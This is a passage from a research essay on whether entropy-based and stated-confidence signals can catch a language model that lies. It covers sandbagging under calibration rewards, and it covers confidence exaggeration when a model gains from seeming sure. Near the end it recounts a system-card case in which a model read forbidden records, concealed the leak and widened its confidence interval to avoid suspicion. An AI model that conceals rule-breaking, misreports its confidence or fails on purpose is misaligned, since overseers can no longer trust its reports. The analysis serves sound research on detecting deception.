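The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the researchers fed the models ready-made right and wrong answers and read the activations at the end of each. The probes were therefore not tested on text the models had produced themselves. Their advantage is also specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for the model Qwen2-7B, about as well as a simple classifier based on activations, which scored 0.91 to 0.97. On *TruthfulQA*, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the classifier stayed at 0.93. Signals drawn from a model's output thus fail where the model is confidently wrong, though its activations may still contain information about the error.

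It isn't always there in usable form, though. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied mistakes that come from misleading associations in the training data. They trained small models on biographies of 20,000 invented people. A setting, ρ, controlled how often a person's surname determined a fact such as the city of birth. With ρ at 0, surnames carried no information and some detectors worked well on people the models had never read about. At 0.9, the models confidently guessed from the surname and most detectors failed, including linear probes.

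The researchers then looked for the same effect in large models, using factual questions from the benchmark *SimpleQA*. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In both GPT-5 and open models, the stronger this association was, the more often ten runs of a model gave the same answer, even when it was wrong. They also tested a range of detectors on two open models, and most did barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

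How common such errors are depends on the model, the questions and the sampling. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of LLaMA3-8B's false answers on one reading test were identical in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agree are wrong. When Simhi and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5, even more of the false answers counted as certain under semantic entropy.

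Training a model to vary its answers more when it is unsure can reduce the problem for honest errors, as the paper on diversity-oriented fine-tuning proposes. A lying model is not unsure, so there is no reason to expect this training to make its answers vary. The results on misconceptions show that semantic entropy fails when a model repeats the same falsehood consistently, but they cannot show how consistently a model would repeat a lie.

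### Do lies come apart under questioning?

A defender of semantic entropy can argue that lies are less stable than the example assumes. A liar has to remember the truth, suppress it and keep the false story straight. If this takes extra work, rephrased or follow-up questions should produce contradictions, which would raise the score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that varying the wording or the scenario could turn their method into a form of cross-examination. The argument assumes both that lying takes extra work and that the extra work makes lies inconsistent.

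There is evidence that models do extra work when they lie. People take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and Morales and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the number of reasoning tokens a model writes before it answers. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for the truth. Gemma wrote about 10% fewer reasoning tokens as a truth-teller than as a liar, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote 51% fewer, and Qwen wrote 68% fewer. Gemma also skipped reasoning in 28% of its truthful trials but only 6% of its lying ones.

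The role of indifference to the truth undermines the simplest explanation, that lying takes extra tokens because the model has to suppress the truth. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth has nothing to suppress, yet two of the models used about as many tokens in this role as when lying, and Qwen used 29% more. Some of the reasoning was about what the role required, and Qwen's also raised the possibility that the instruction was a test of its safety training. The extra tokens may therefore come from following an unusual instruction, in which case a model that lies for its own reasons might not produce them.

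Measurements inside the models are no more conclusive. *Rift* (2026) reports that when two small models made up their own lies, those lies left a larger trace in their activations than truthful answers about the same facts. The trace grew further when the prompt told the model to hide the lie, but that prompt was also longer, and according to the paper, length alone could have caused the increase. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested the prediction that deception reliably raises entropy, using next-token entropy read from the model's inner layers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the difference between honest and deceptive responses varied in size and direction. On one dataset, deceptive responses had higher entropy in the two smaller models and lower entropy in the two larger ones. These results count against any general rule that lying makes a model's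 output more random, although next-token entropy is not the same as semantic entropy.

The best evidence that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would miss out on a pay rise by correcting the mistake. The model has to recommend either telling the manager or keeping quiet. When the researchers reworded the dilemma, reran the model with new random seeds, or added noise to its activations, recommendations to deceive changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

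Some of this asymmetry would appear even if deceptive answers were not especially fragile, because the models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they had to answer at once. A model that recommended honesty in 80% of its runs on every dilemma would reverse a deceptive first answer in 80% of reruns and an honest one in only 20%. The researchers have other evidence that does not depend on this imbalance. They took pairs of runs with the same recommendation and moved step by step from the internal state of one to that of the other. In one Gemma model, the recommendation held all the way for every honest pair but for only 84% of the deceptive pairs. In a smaller Qwen model, it held for all pairs of both kinds until the researchers added noise.

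A more basic limitation is that these models were giving advice. A model that recommends that a user stay silent is not itself lying, and these models had no goal that depended on the answer. A model that is undecided about a dilemma will change its recommendation from run to run, but one that has settled on deceiving someone could answer consistently.

Follow-up questions can expose contradictions in a model's answers. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Later in the same conversation, they asked a simpler question about part of the chain. They counted the cases in which a model got the long question wrong but the short one right, and for most models these became more common as the chains grew. The researchers interpret the short answer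 as what the model believes and the long one as what it chose to express. But longer chains are also harder to follow, and the researchers concede that they can't distinguish deception from guessing by this count alone, so they also measure whether the errors consistently favor one answer. An honest model that used a biased shortcut could show both patterns, so the contradictions may not be lies.

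Their paper also contains an invented example in which a model names Intel as the maker of the first commercial microprocessor in three runs out of three. When the user mentions being a loyal customer of Intel's rival AMD, the model names AMD in all three runs. The semantic entropy is 0 within each wording and 0.69 when the six answers are pooled. Pooling reveals the contradiction because one wording leaves out the remark about AMD, and with it the reason to flatter the user. A paraphrase that kept the remark would have left the false answer in place. The neutral questions in the MASK benchmark likewise work for models that become honest once the pressure is gone. A strategic deceiver could repeat the lie if it recognised such a question as a check on its earlier statement.

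More capable models also seem better at keeping their answers consistent. In small preliminary tests in 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues found that models answered paraphrased questions more consistently as they grew larger or used more computation per answer. The researchers also trained models with a judge that systematically marked false statements about fruit as true. After this training, GPT-3.5 said that apples were square, although the text it was given said they were round. When asked whether it was sure, it confirmed the answer, even though it had not been trained to confirm its falsehoods. Less direct questions gave mixed results. The same model insisted that bananas were green, yet it suggested a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow in a painting. In another scenario that called for something yellow, it chose an apple.

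The remaining argument is a conjecture that a model's lies may vary between runs when it has to invent details. A model can easily repeat that a trial succeeded, but it may have no ready answer if someone asks how many months the drug added to patients' lives. It would have to invent a figure, and ten separate runs might produce ten different figures. A model reporting a real result would give the same figure each time. Farquhar and colleagues already use a similar procedure to detect honest errors. They split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims, generate questions about each claim, and compare several fresh answers. None of the studies above tested this on deliberate lies. It might not work, because models tend to produce certain numbers more than others, and ten runs that each invent a figure may well invent the same one.

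## Whether token probabilities are harder to fake than words

Semantic entropy depends only on what a model writes, and a model can write anything. Token probabilities come from the computation behind each word, so some researchers expect them to be harder to manipulate. The usual measure is per-token entropy, which is how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens at each step.

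### Entropy within a single answer

At position t in an answer, a model gives each token v in its vocabulary a probability p_t(v). The entropy at that position is

H_t = −Σ p_t(v) ln p_t(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The score for an answer is usually the average over its tokens.

Suppose someone asks who wrote a novel and the model answers "Jane Austen", with each name counting as one token. Suppose also that it gives a probability of 0.6 to "Jane", 0.3 to "Charlotte" and 0.1 to "Emily", so the entropy at the first position is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. After writing "Jane", it gives 0.99 to "Austen" and 0.01 to one other surname, for an entropy of 0.06. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the first name, but averaging over the two tokens gives 0.48, about half the entropy at that position.

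Per-token entropy needs only one run of the model, rather than the several that semantic entropy needs, but it ignores meaning. A model that always names Canberra as Australia's capital may be equally likely to begin its answer with "Canberra" or "The". The entropy at the first token is then 0.69 nats, although the semantic entropy of the answers is 0.

The measure works fairly well on honest errors. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, reason that a model has more plausible next tokens when it hallucinates than when its answer has good support in the training data. Their detector takes the average and maximum token entropy of an answer, converts each to a percentile among the token entropies of answers already judged free of hallucination, and takes the geometric mean of the two percentiles. Across ten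 models and eight sets of questions, it outperformed other methods that use one run and no access to the model's internals, and it did about as well as methods that compare several runs.

Villani and colleagues also prove that the detector's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that hallucinated answers have higher average and maximum entropy than faithful ones. This assumption is plausible when a model is guessing, but isn't guaranteed to hold when it is lying.

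### Two theorems about what a supervisor can see

Mason and Anand make a broader claim for these signals in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They begin with stated confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36 across four model families. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, and the models reported more confidence in plausible fabrications, such as details of an invented syndrome, than in correct answers. If the reversal were reliable, a user who knew about it beforehand could treat high confidence as a warning sign, which would turn these figures into 0.64 to 0.72.

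Mason and Anand attribute the problem to what a supervisor can observe. Their first theorem concerns a model that receives only a question. In their example, the question is what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and declines to answer in world B, where there is no such researcher. They call a model honest with margin ε if it responds this way with probability at least 1 − ε.

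The model receives the same question in both worlds, so it gives each possible reply the same probability in both. Honesty requires it to state the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε in world A and to decline with probability at least 1 − ε in world B. No single reply can do both, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. Honesty in both worlds would require them to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 when ε is below 0.5, so no model can be honest in both. With ε = 0.1, for example, the model would have to state the right conclusion at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time.

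A model that can search for documents avoids this contradiction, because the search results can differ between the worlds. The second theorem concerns whether training can teach such a model to be honest. It applies when the supervisor who rewards the model's replies has a limited budget for checking them, and checking a plausible claim about the study would exceed that budget. The supervisor then sees the same question and the same unchecked reply in both worlds and gives the same reward. Training changes the model in the same way in both worlds, so it provides no signal to make the claim in world A and decline in world B. Adding more supervisors does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

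Mason and Anand checked the core of both proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. For the second theorem, the Lean proof shows that the training updates are identical, but the conclusion that no training method can produce honesty rests on an informal argument. That argument doesn't account for generalisation. A model might learn to decline to answer questions that the supervisor has the resources to check, and then do the same on questions that the supervisor can't check.

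The theorems describe a model that may not know whether the study exists, but lies are also difficult to detect when claims are hard to check. An investor who can't afford to verify the result of a drug trial can't tell a false report of success from a true one by reading it.

### From the theorems to the remedy

The proposed remedy is to show the supervisor the model's per-token entropy along with the text. This does not help with the first theorem, because a model that receives the same question in both worlds has the same token probabilities in both, and so the same entropy. Mason and Anand therefore rely on outside sources of information to get around the first theorem, and on signals such as entropy to get around the second. Entropy helps only if it differs between well-founded answers and fabrications, and whether it does is a matter for experiment.

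Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each answered 200 questions, half with known answers and half without, such as questions about nonexistent people, future events and invented citations. Per-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text, such as length or hedging, exceeded 0.70. Estimated accuracy was 75.8% if nobody checked the answers. Checking 30% of them would raise it to 87.6% if length determined which ones to check, and to 90.2% if entropy did.

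The 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The models' entropies also tended to rise and fall on the same questions, with a rank correlation of 0.762, which Mason and Anand take as evidence that the signal depends more on the question than on the model. Such a signal is useful for spotting questions that no model can answer, but less useful for spotting lies, because a model can lie about a question it knows the answer to, such as the investor's.

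None of the experiments included such a case. Mason and Anand call some fabrications "plausible lies", but the models had no reason to mislead anyone, and the set-up did not establish that they had the correct information and wrote something else.

When the models produced citations, the invented ones had lower entropy than the real ones, so a detector that flags high entropy would flag real citations more often than invented ones. Mason and Anand explain that a model can fluently write a citation in the usual format, but a real one requires specific details that the model may be less sure of. For citation questions, they added a lookup to check whether the source exists, which raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when 30% of answers were checked.

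The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications usually have higher or lower entropy. One passage and a caption comparing answerable and unanswerable questions associate fabrication with low entropy, but another caption describes low entropy for a known fact and high entropy for a fabrication. The citation result is a reversal only if fabrications normally have higher entropy.

### A settled lie

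Mason and Anand argue that, "under standard training", a model can't adjust its entropy separately from its correctness. It can learn to sound sure while it fabricates, but they think it can't produce wrong tokens with low entropy, because the probabilities and the choice of token come from the same computation.

The shared computation ties entropy to the model's choice of token, but not to the truth. Standard training first rewards a model for predicting the token that came next in its training text, whether or not that text was true. Low entropy means the model has settled on a token, which may be a false one. Mason and Anand list confident hallucinations among the failures of their signal.

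Such errors occur even when a model has shown that it knows the answer, as with the reworded questions in *HACK*. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same kind, found in one test that about 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in a base Mistral model, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. These were probably honest errors, but they show that a false answer can have high token probability even when the model knows the right one.

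A deceptive model may not need to adjust its entropy. Once it is set to say that the trial succeeded, the word "succeeded" is easy to predict, so entropy is low. That low entropy accurately measures how settled the wording is.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) shows this process in a single example. The researchers told a Llama model to lie in one word about the capital of Australia, and read its internal predictions over the last few tokens of the prompt. The model first predicted "Canberra" with low entropy. Two tokens later its predictions were split among New York, Sydney and Perth, with higher entropy, and by the end of the prompt it had settled on Melbourne. This rise in entropy came before the model wrote anything, so per-token entropy computed only from its answer would miss it. In larger tests of instructed falsehoods, Asad and colleagues found that per-token entropy rose in one model and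 fell in another, so it gave no common sign of deception.

Entropy could be more useful against a model that hides its doubt. If a model guesses a date and calls it certain, its token probabilities at that point may still be spread over several years. To hide this, the model would have to change those probabilities as well as its wording, so in this case they are harder to fake than words.

Written reasoning weakens this advantage. A model that picks the date while reasoning and then copies it into the answer will give the copied date a high probability. Any doubt about the date would show up only in the entropy of the reasoning, if at all.

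### What training does to entropy

Mason and Anand also write that no standard training objective optimises entropy. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is an exception, because developers often add an entropy term to keep the model trying different approaches. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning affected a 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems. Before this training, the model generally gave its correct solutions higher probability than its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so token probability became a worse guide to correctness even though nobody had trained the model to deceive.

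They then added entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training goal. The model became more overconfident when the coefficient was negative and less so when it was positive. In another run, they kept entropy near its original level. The model's score on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Developers can therefore maintain entropy without losing accuracy, at least on this task. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports that rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model only for correct answers made it more confident even when it was wrong.

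Other researchers have trained models directly on token entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were rewarded for low entropy and given no information about which answers were right. Their accuracy improved, which supports Mason and Anand's view that entropy and correctness are linked in ordinary problem-solving. However, according to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a reward for low entropy can also make a model produce the same character whatever the prompt. Pushing entropy down too hard thus visibly damages the text, but that damage doesn't prevent a model from giving high probability to a false statement.

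The probabilities can also change after training while the preferred answer stays the same. One common method is to change the temperature, the number that divides the raw scores behind the probabilities. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56 nats, but the first token is still more likely. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that predicts a temperature for each token, which improved calibration without undoing the gains from earlier training.

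These changes, all made by developers, show that the link between entropy and correctness depends on how a model was trained and run, but not that a model can control its entropy by choice while answering. Mason and Anand leave open whether training aimed at deceiving the supervisor could break the link.

### When the provider keeps the probabilities

Anyone can compute per-token entropy for a model with downloadable weights. For other models, this depends on what the provider releases. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) says OpenAI and DeepSeek let users retrieve token probabilities for certain models. Even a partial release can help. Mason and Anand tested five more models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, using only the five most likely tokens at each position, and obtained AUROC values of 0.65 to 0.88.

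Access has since narrowed. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The documentation for AI SDK, a programming toolkit, lists them as unavailable for GPT-6 and later models. According to OpenAI's guide, users can't see the reasoning tokens, and GPT-6.2 models reject requests to turn reasoning off. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning for doubt or make the model answer without reasoning.

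When a provider exports only text, outsiders depend on it to detect even honest guesses from token probabilities. Mason and Anand conclude that only the provider can then verify the model's honesty, but this overstates what the provider gains, since token probabilities would not necessarily expose a settled lie to it either. Outsiders can still ask the model how sure it is, or sample several answers and estimate semantic entropy by counting how many share each meaning. However, AI SDK's documentation indicates that GPT-6 and later models don't accept a temperature setting, so users can't control how random those samples are.

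## Stated confidence as a report the model chooses

When a provider withholds token probabilities, the easiest remaining signal to collect is the model's stated confidence. It takes one extra line in the prompt and works with any model that produces text. It is also the easiest signal to falsify, because the model writes it the same way it writes the answer.

### How researchers ask

Most researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had models return a short answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in the same reply. Others give the model a list of phrases. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to pick a phrase from their ten-step scale without reasoning or explaining. Each phrase had a stated range of probabilities, so "Likely" meant 0.6 to 0.7.

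A third option is P(True), the probability a model gives to the token "True" when asked about its own answer. Measuring it requires access to token probabilities, because the model doesn't write the figure down. Meyer and colleagues lacked that access, so they asked the model in a second call to estimate the chance that its answer was right, and called the result P(True). Their version is another stated number, and even the original offers little protection against a model that has decided to call its lie true, because such a model would give "True" a high probability.

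How much a model writes before it reports its confidence also affects how informative the report is. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, put 270 questions, from trivia to competition mathematics, to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. When the model had to answer at once, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. When it first reasoned for 100 to 500 tokens, the AUROC rose to 0.80. On purely factual questions, longer reasoning improved the confidence reports without making the answers more accurate.

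Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict DeepSeek's answer. When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, the second model's uncertainty detected DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own report did (0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of confidence to consult and must write out alternatives before it can judge them. This goes further than their data, since a model can hold information that it fails to report, and Kumaran and colleagues found information about confidence in another model's activations. The experiment does suggest that an outsider who can see the reasoning can check the stated number against the doubts expressed there, although the model wrote both.

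### How accurate honest reports are

On easy factual questions, recent models are good at ranking their own answers by how likely they are to be correct. Meyer and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 questions from the trivia benchmark *TriviaQA*, then excluded one whose answer proved disputed when they checked the errors by hand. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. They also measured how often three further samples agreed with the original answer, a method loosely related to semantic entropy. Its AUROC was only 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, partly because all three samples sometimes repeated the same mistake.

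The high figures rest on only nine mistakes by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet, so a couple of different errors could have changed them noticeably. When the researchers kept the answers fixed but asked for confidence in two other, equivalent ways, the confidence given for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system that shows users only answers above that threshold would therefore have shown or hidden some answers because of the phrasing of the request.

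*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence matches its own probabilities. On eight classification tasks, 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families reported their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the study compared each report with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135. At that level, one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

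These results are compatible because Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with correctness, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with token probabilities, which are an imperfect guide to correctness. The models and tasks also differed. The correlation was weak partly because many models gave nearly every answer a high score, such as 8 or 10, which left little variation to compare. Models trained to follow instructions also had token probabilities bunched near 1.

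The comparison with internal probabilities is more relevant to deception, because the non-adversarial assumption concerns the link between a signal and the model's internal state. Zhang and colleagues found that this link is weak even in models with no reason to mislead. They also found that putting remarks such as criticism or approval before the question raised the models' stated confidence without bringing it closer to their internal probabilities.

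Some of the latest models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In Mason and Anand's experiment, four small models were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers.

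### Confidence and action

Stated confidence may track what a model is prepared to do with an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence without telling them another stage would follow. He then showed each model its answer and had it choose between sending the answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know".

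In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted correctness weakly, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities. Stated confidence usually predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted correctness, and the difference in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 when the models chose from a list of phrases. Token probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other. Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but distinguished right from wrong answers barely better than chance. In four reasoning models, which were also tested on harder questions, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness.

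Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a readout of the model's readiness to stand behind its answer. A model lying to an investor about a failed drug trial would be fully ready to do so. If the interpretation also holds for deceptive models, such a model could report high confidence in the lie without disguising any doubt. In Asad and colleagues' terms, its stated confidence would be commitment rather than reported belief. Kumaran's models had no reason to deceive, so his results only make this prediction plausible.

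Other actions match stated confidence less well. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then told them the market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. Suppose the market gives an event a 25% chance and the model gives it 50%. A dollar bet on the event returns four dollars if it happens, or two dollars on average by the model's estimate, so the model should bet on it.

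All the models except Gemma bet on the correct side in every version of a practice round with a fair coin. With real events, no model chose the side that matched its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their own estimates more than half the time. The models may have learned something from the odds, which they saw only when they placed the bet, but a model that partly trusts the market should bet less and has no reason to switch sides. The bets weren't random either, since the models mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the instructions about risk.

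In another test, Pal and colleagues offered the models a search tool that would always find the right answer, and told them to use it only if they were unsure. Models often failed to search even when their measured confidence was close to zero. For Mistral, stated confidence had practically no relation to whether it searched. Better calibration also correlated only weakly with consistent behaviour, averaging 0.17 across the experiments.

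These results make it difficult to catch a lying model by comparing what it says with how it bets, because models with no reason to lie also act against their stated confidence. Pal and colleagues suggest two reasons, which may both apply. The methods of asking may not capture the belief a model acts on, or the model may not have one fixed belief that governs both what it says and what it does.

A model's bets can still indicate how likely its answers are to be correct. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on their own predictions, with a running score and instructions to win as much as possible. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while very small bets were much less reliable. Betting made the models' confidence easier to see, but their accuracy rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Fictional stakes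 encourage honesty only if winning coins is one of the model's goals.

### Rewarding an honest number

Statisticians use scoring rules to reward honest forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse in expectation.

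The Brier score is a common example. Let r be the reported confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is (r − y)², so a low score is good. If the model believes that its answer has a probability p of being right, it expects a loss of (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report r appears only in (r − p)², which is smallest when r = p, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected loss. An honest model still has an expected loss of p(1 − p) because it doesn't know whether its answer is right. When p = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.28 for a report of 0.8, and 0.40 for a report of 1.

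ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to compare 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. A model that guesses at random and honestly reports 25% has an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mainly because it was overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books. Since the loss includes p(1 − p), a good score can reflect knowledge as well as candour.

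Developers can also use the Brier score as a training reward, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding calibration alone can give a model an incentive to fail on purpose. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.24 if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly. If it sandbags by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence near 0, its loss is close to 0 and its confidence report is still accurate.

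Adding one point for a correct answer removes the incentive to fail on purpose. The honest attempt then scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while the deliberate error still scores about 0. But if the Brier loss counts three times as much, the honest attempt scores 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, and failing on purpose scores higher again. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with badly balanced rewards learned to fail on purpose on some questions in ordinary datasets, while models trained with well-designed rewards resisted it.

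Even a well-designed reward assumes that the model gains nothing else from its report. Suppose that seeming sure brings an outside gain of λr, where λ (lambda) measures how much the model values it. The gain might come from users who accept confident answers more readily. The model then does best by minimising its expected loss minus this gain:

(r − p)² + p(1 − p) − λr.

The slope of this expression with respect to r is 2(r − p) − λ, which is zero at r = p + λ/2. The best report is this value, or 1 if the value exceeds 1. With p = 0.6 and λ = 0.4, the best report is 0.8.

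| Report | Expected Brier loss | Outside gain | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Raising the reported confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.04 to the loss and 0.08 to the gain, so the model gains more than it loses by exaggerating. If λ is negative, the model benefits from seeming unsure and reports too little confidence.

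If λ were the same for every question, a researcher could correct for the exaggeration, and the answers would keep their ranking as long as the reports stayed below 1. But a model with a particular goal gains more from stating high confidence on some questions than on others. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right on a question where it gains nothing from confidence, and a 50% chance on one where λ is 0.6. It will report 0.7 on the first and 0.8 on the second, which reverses their order in a way that no single correction can repair.

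Scoring deters outright lies more than small exaggerations, because the added loss grows with the square of the gap between the model's stated confidence and its honest estimate. If users accept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, a model with an honest estimate of 0.6 can reach the threshold by adding 0.04 to its loss. A model that gives its statement a 2% chance of being true would add about 0.61. It would still lie if the lie were worth more than that to it, or if it expected nobody to check the statement and apply the score.

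The same problem arises with human experts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would benefit from the rental, so an ordinary scoring rule can leave the forecaster with a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

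Boutilier's remedy is to design the scoring rule so that it offsets the expert's interest in the decision. In the example with λ = 0.4, the researcher would subtract 0.4r from the model's score, which cancels the outside gain and makes 0.6 the best report again. The researcher has to know λ to do this. If they think it is 0.3, an outside gain of 0.1r remains and the model reports 0.65. Boutilier shows more generally that bounding the uncertainty about an expert's interests also bounds the misreporting. But nobody has a reliable way to measure a language model's interests, and they may differ from one conversation to the next.

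A proper scoring rule therefore ensures honest reports only if the reports don't affect the model's other goals, or if any resulting incentive to misreport is exactly offset. Training with such a rule may still be useful, because a model can learn to report its confidence accurately as a habit and keep doing so when it isn't being scored. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the habit will last when misreporting would serve another goal.

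### A confidence interval widened to avoid suspicion

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes an earlier version of the model misstating its confidence for a reason of its own. The model was working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results.

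According to section 4.5.4.2 of the card, the model didn't disclose this and submitted the leaked figure as its own answer. It also had to give a confidence interval, a range around its estimate showing how precise it is. The model knew the exact figure but deliberately widened the interval, writing in its reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

The summary that opens the card's alignment assessment describes what appears to be the same episode somewhat differently. In the summary, the model tries to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer, and reasons that its final submission shouldn't be too accurate. This suggests that it may have changed the answer, whereas in the detailed version it submits the leaked value and disguises only its certainty. In both versions, the model conceals what it has seen and explains why in reasoning that Anthropic could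 read.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations for features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have matched with particular concepts. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. As the model constructed the interval, features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. The activation verbalizer's description of this stage included the phrase "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

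*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article by the news outlet Transformer, takes this as a sign that the model knew exactly what it was doing. The activations alone would be weaker evidence, because an active feature doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour that accompanies it, and the verbalizer's descriptions are a model's interpretation. But here the written reasoning gives the same motive, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the features.

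The episode fits the definition of strategic deception fairly well. The model had a short-term goal, to get its work accepted without revealing the leak, and it chose an interval that a reader would find believable. In the scoring example's terms, λ was negative, because the model stood to gain by seeming less sure than it was. If the task also rewarded narrow intervals, the model gave up part of that reward to avoid suspicion.

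One case is enough to show that the non-adversarial assumption can fail for stated confidence without a researcher instructing the model to deceive, but not how often this happens. Anthropic puts cover-ups of rule violations by earlier versions of Mythos Preview at less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and its automated monitoring found clear examples in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic did not observe the behaviour in the final version, but warns that cover-ups may be more common in other settings. Monitoring could also miss a model that didn't write down its motive.

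The case also gives no direct evidence about how a model reports its confidence when it gives a false answer to deceive someone. In the detailed account, the submitted answer was correct, and the false impression was about how the model had obtained it. A check that flags uncertain answers would have had no false answer to catch, and an ordinary calibration test would at most have shown that the model was slightly underconfident.

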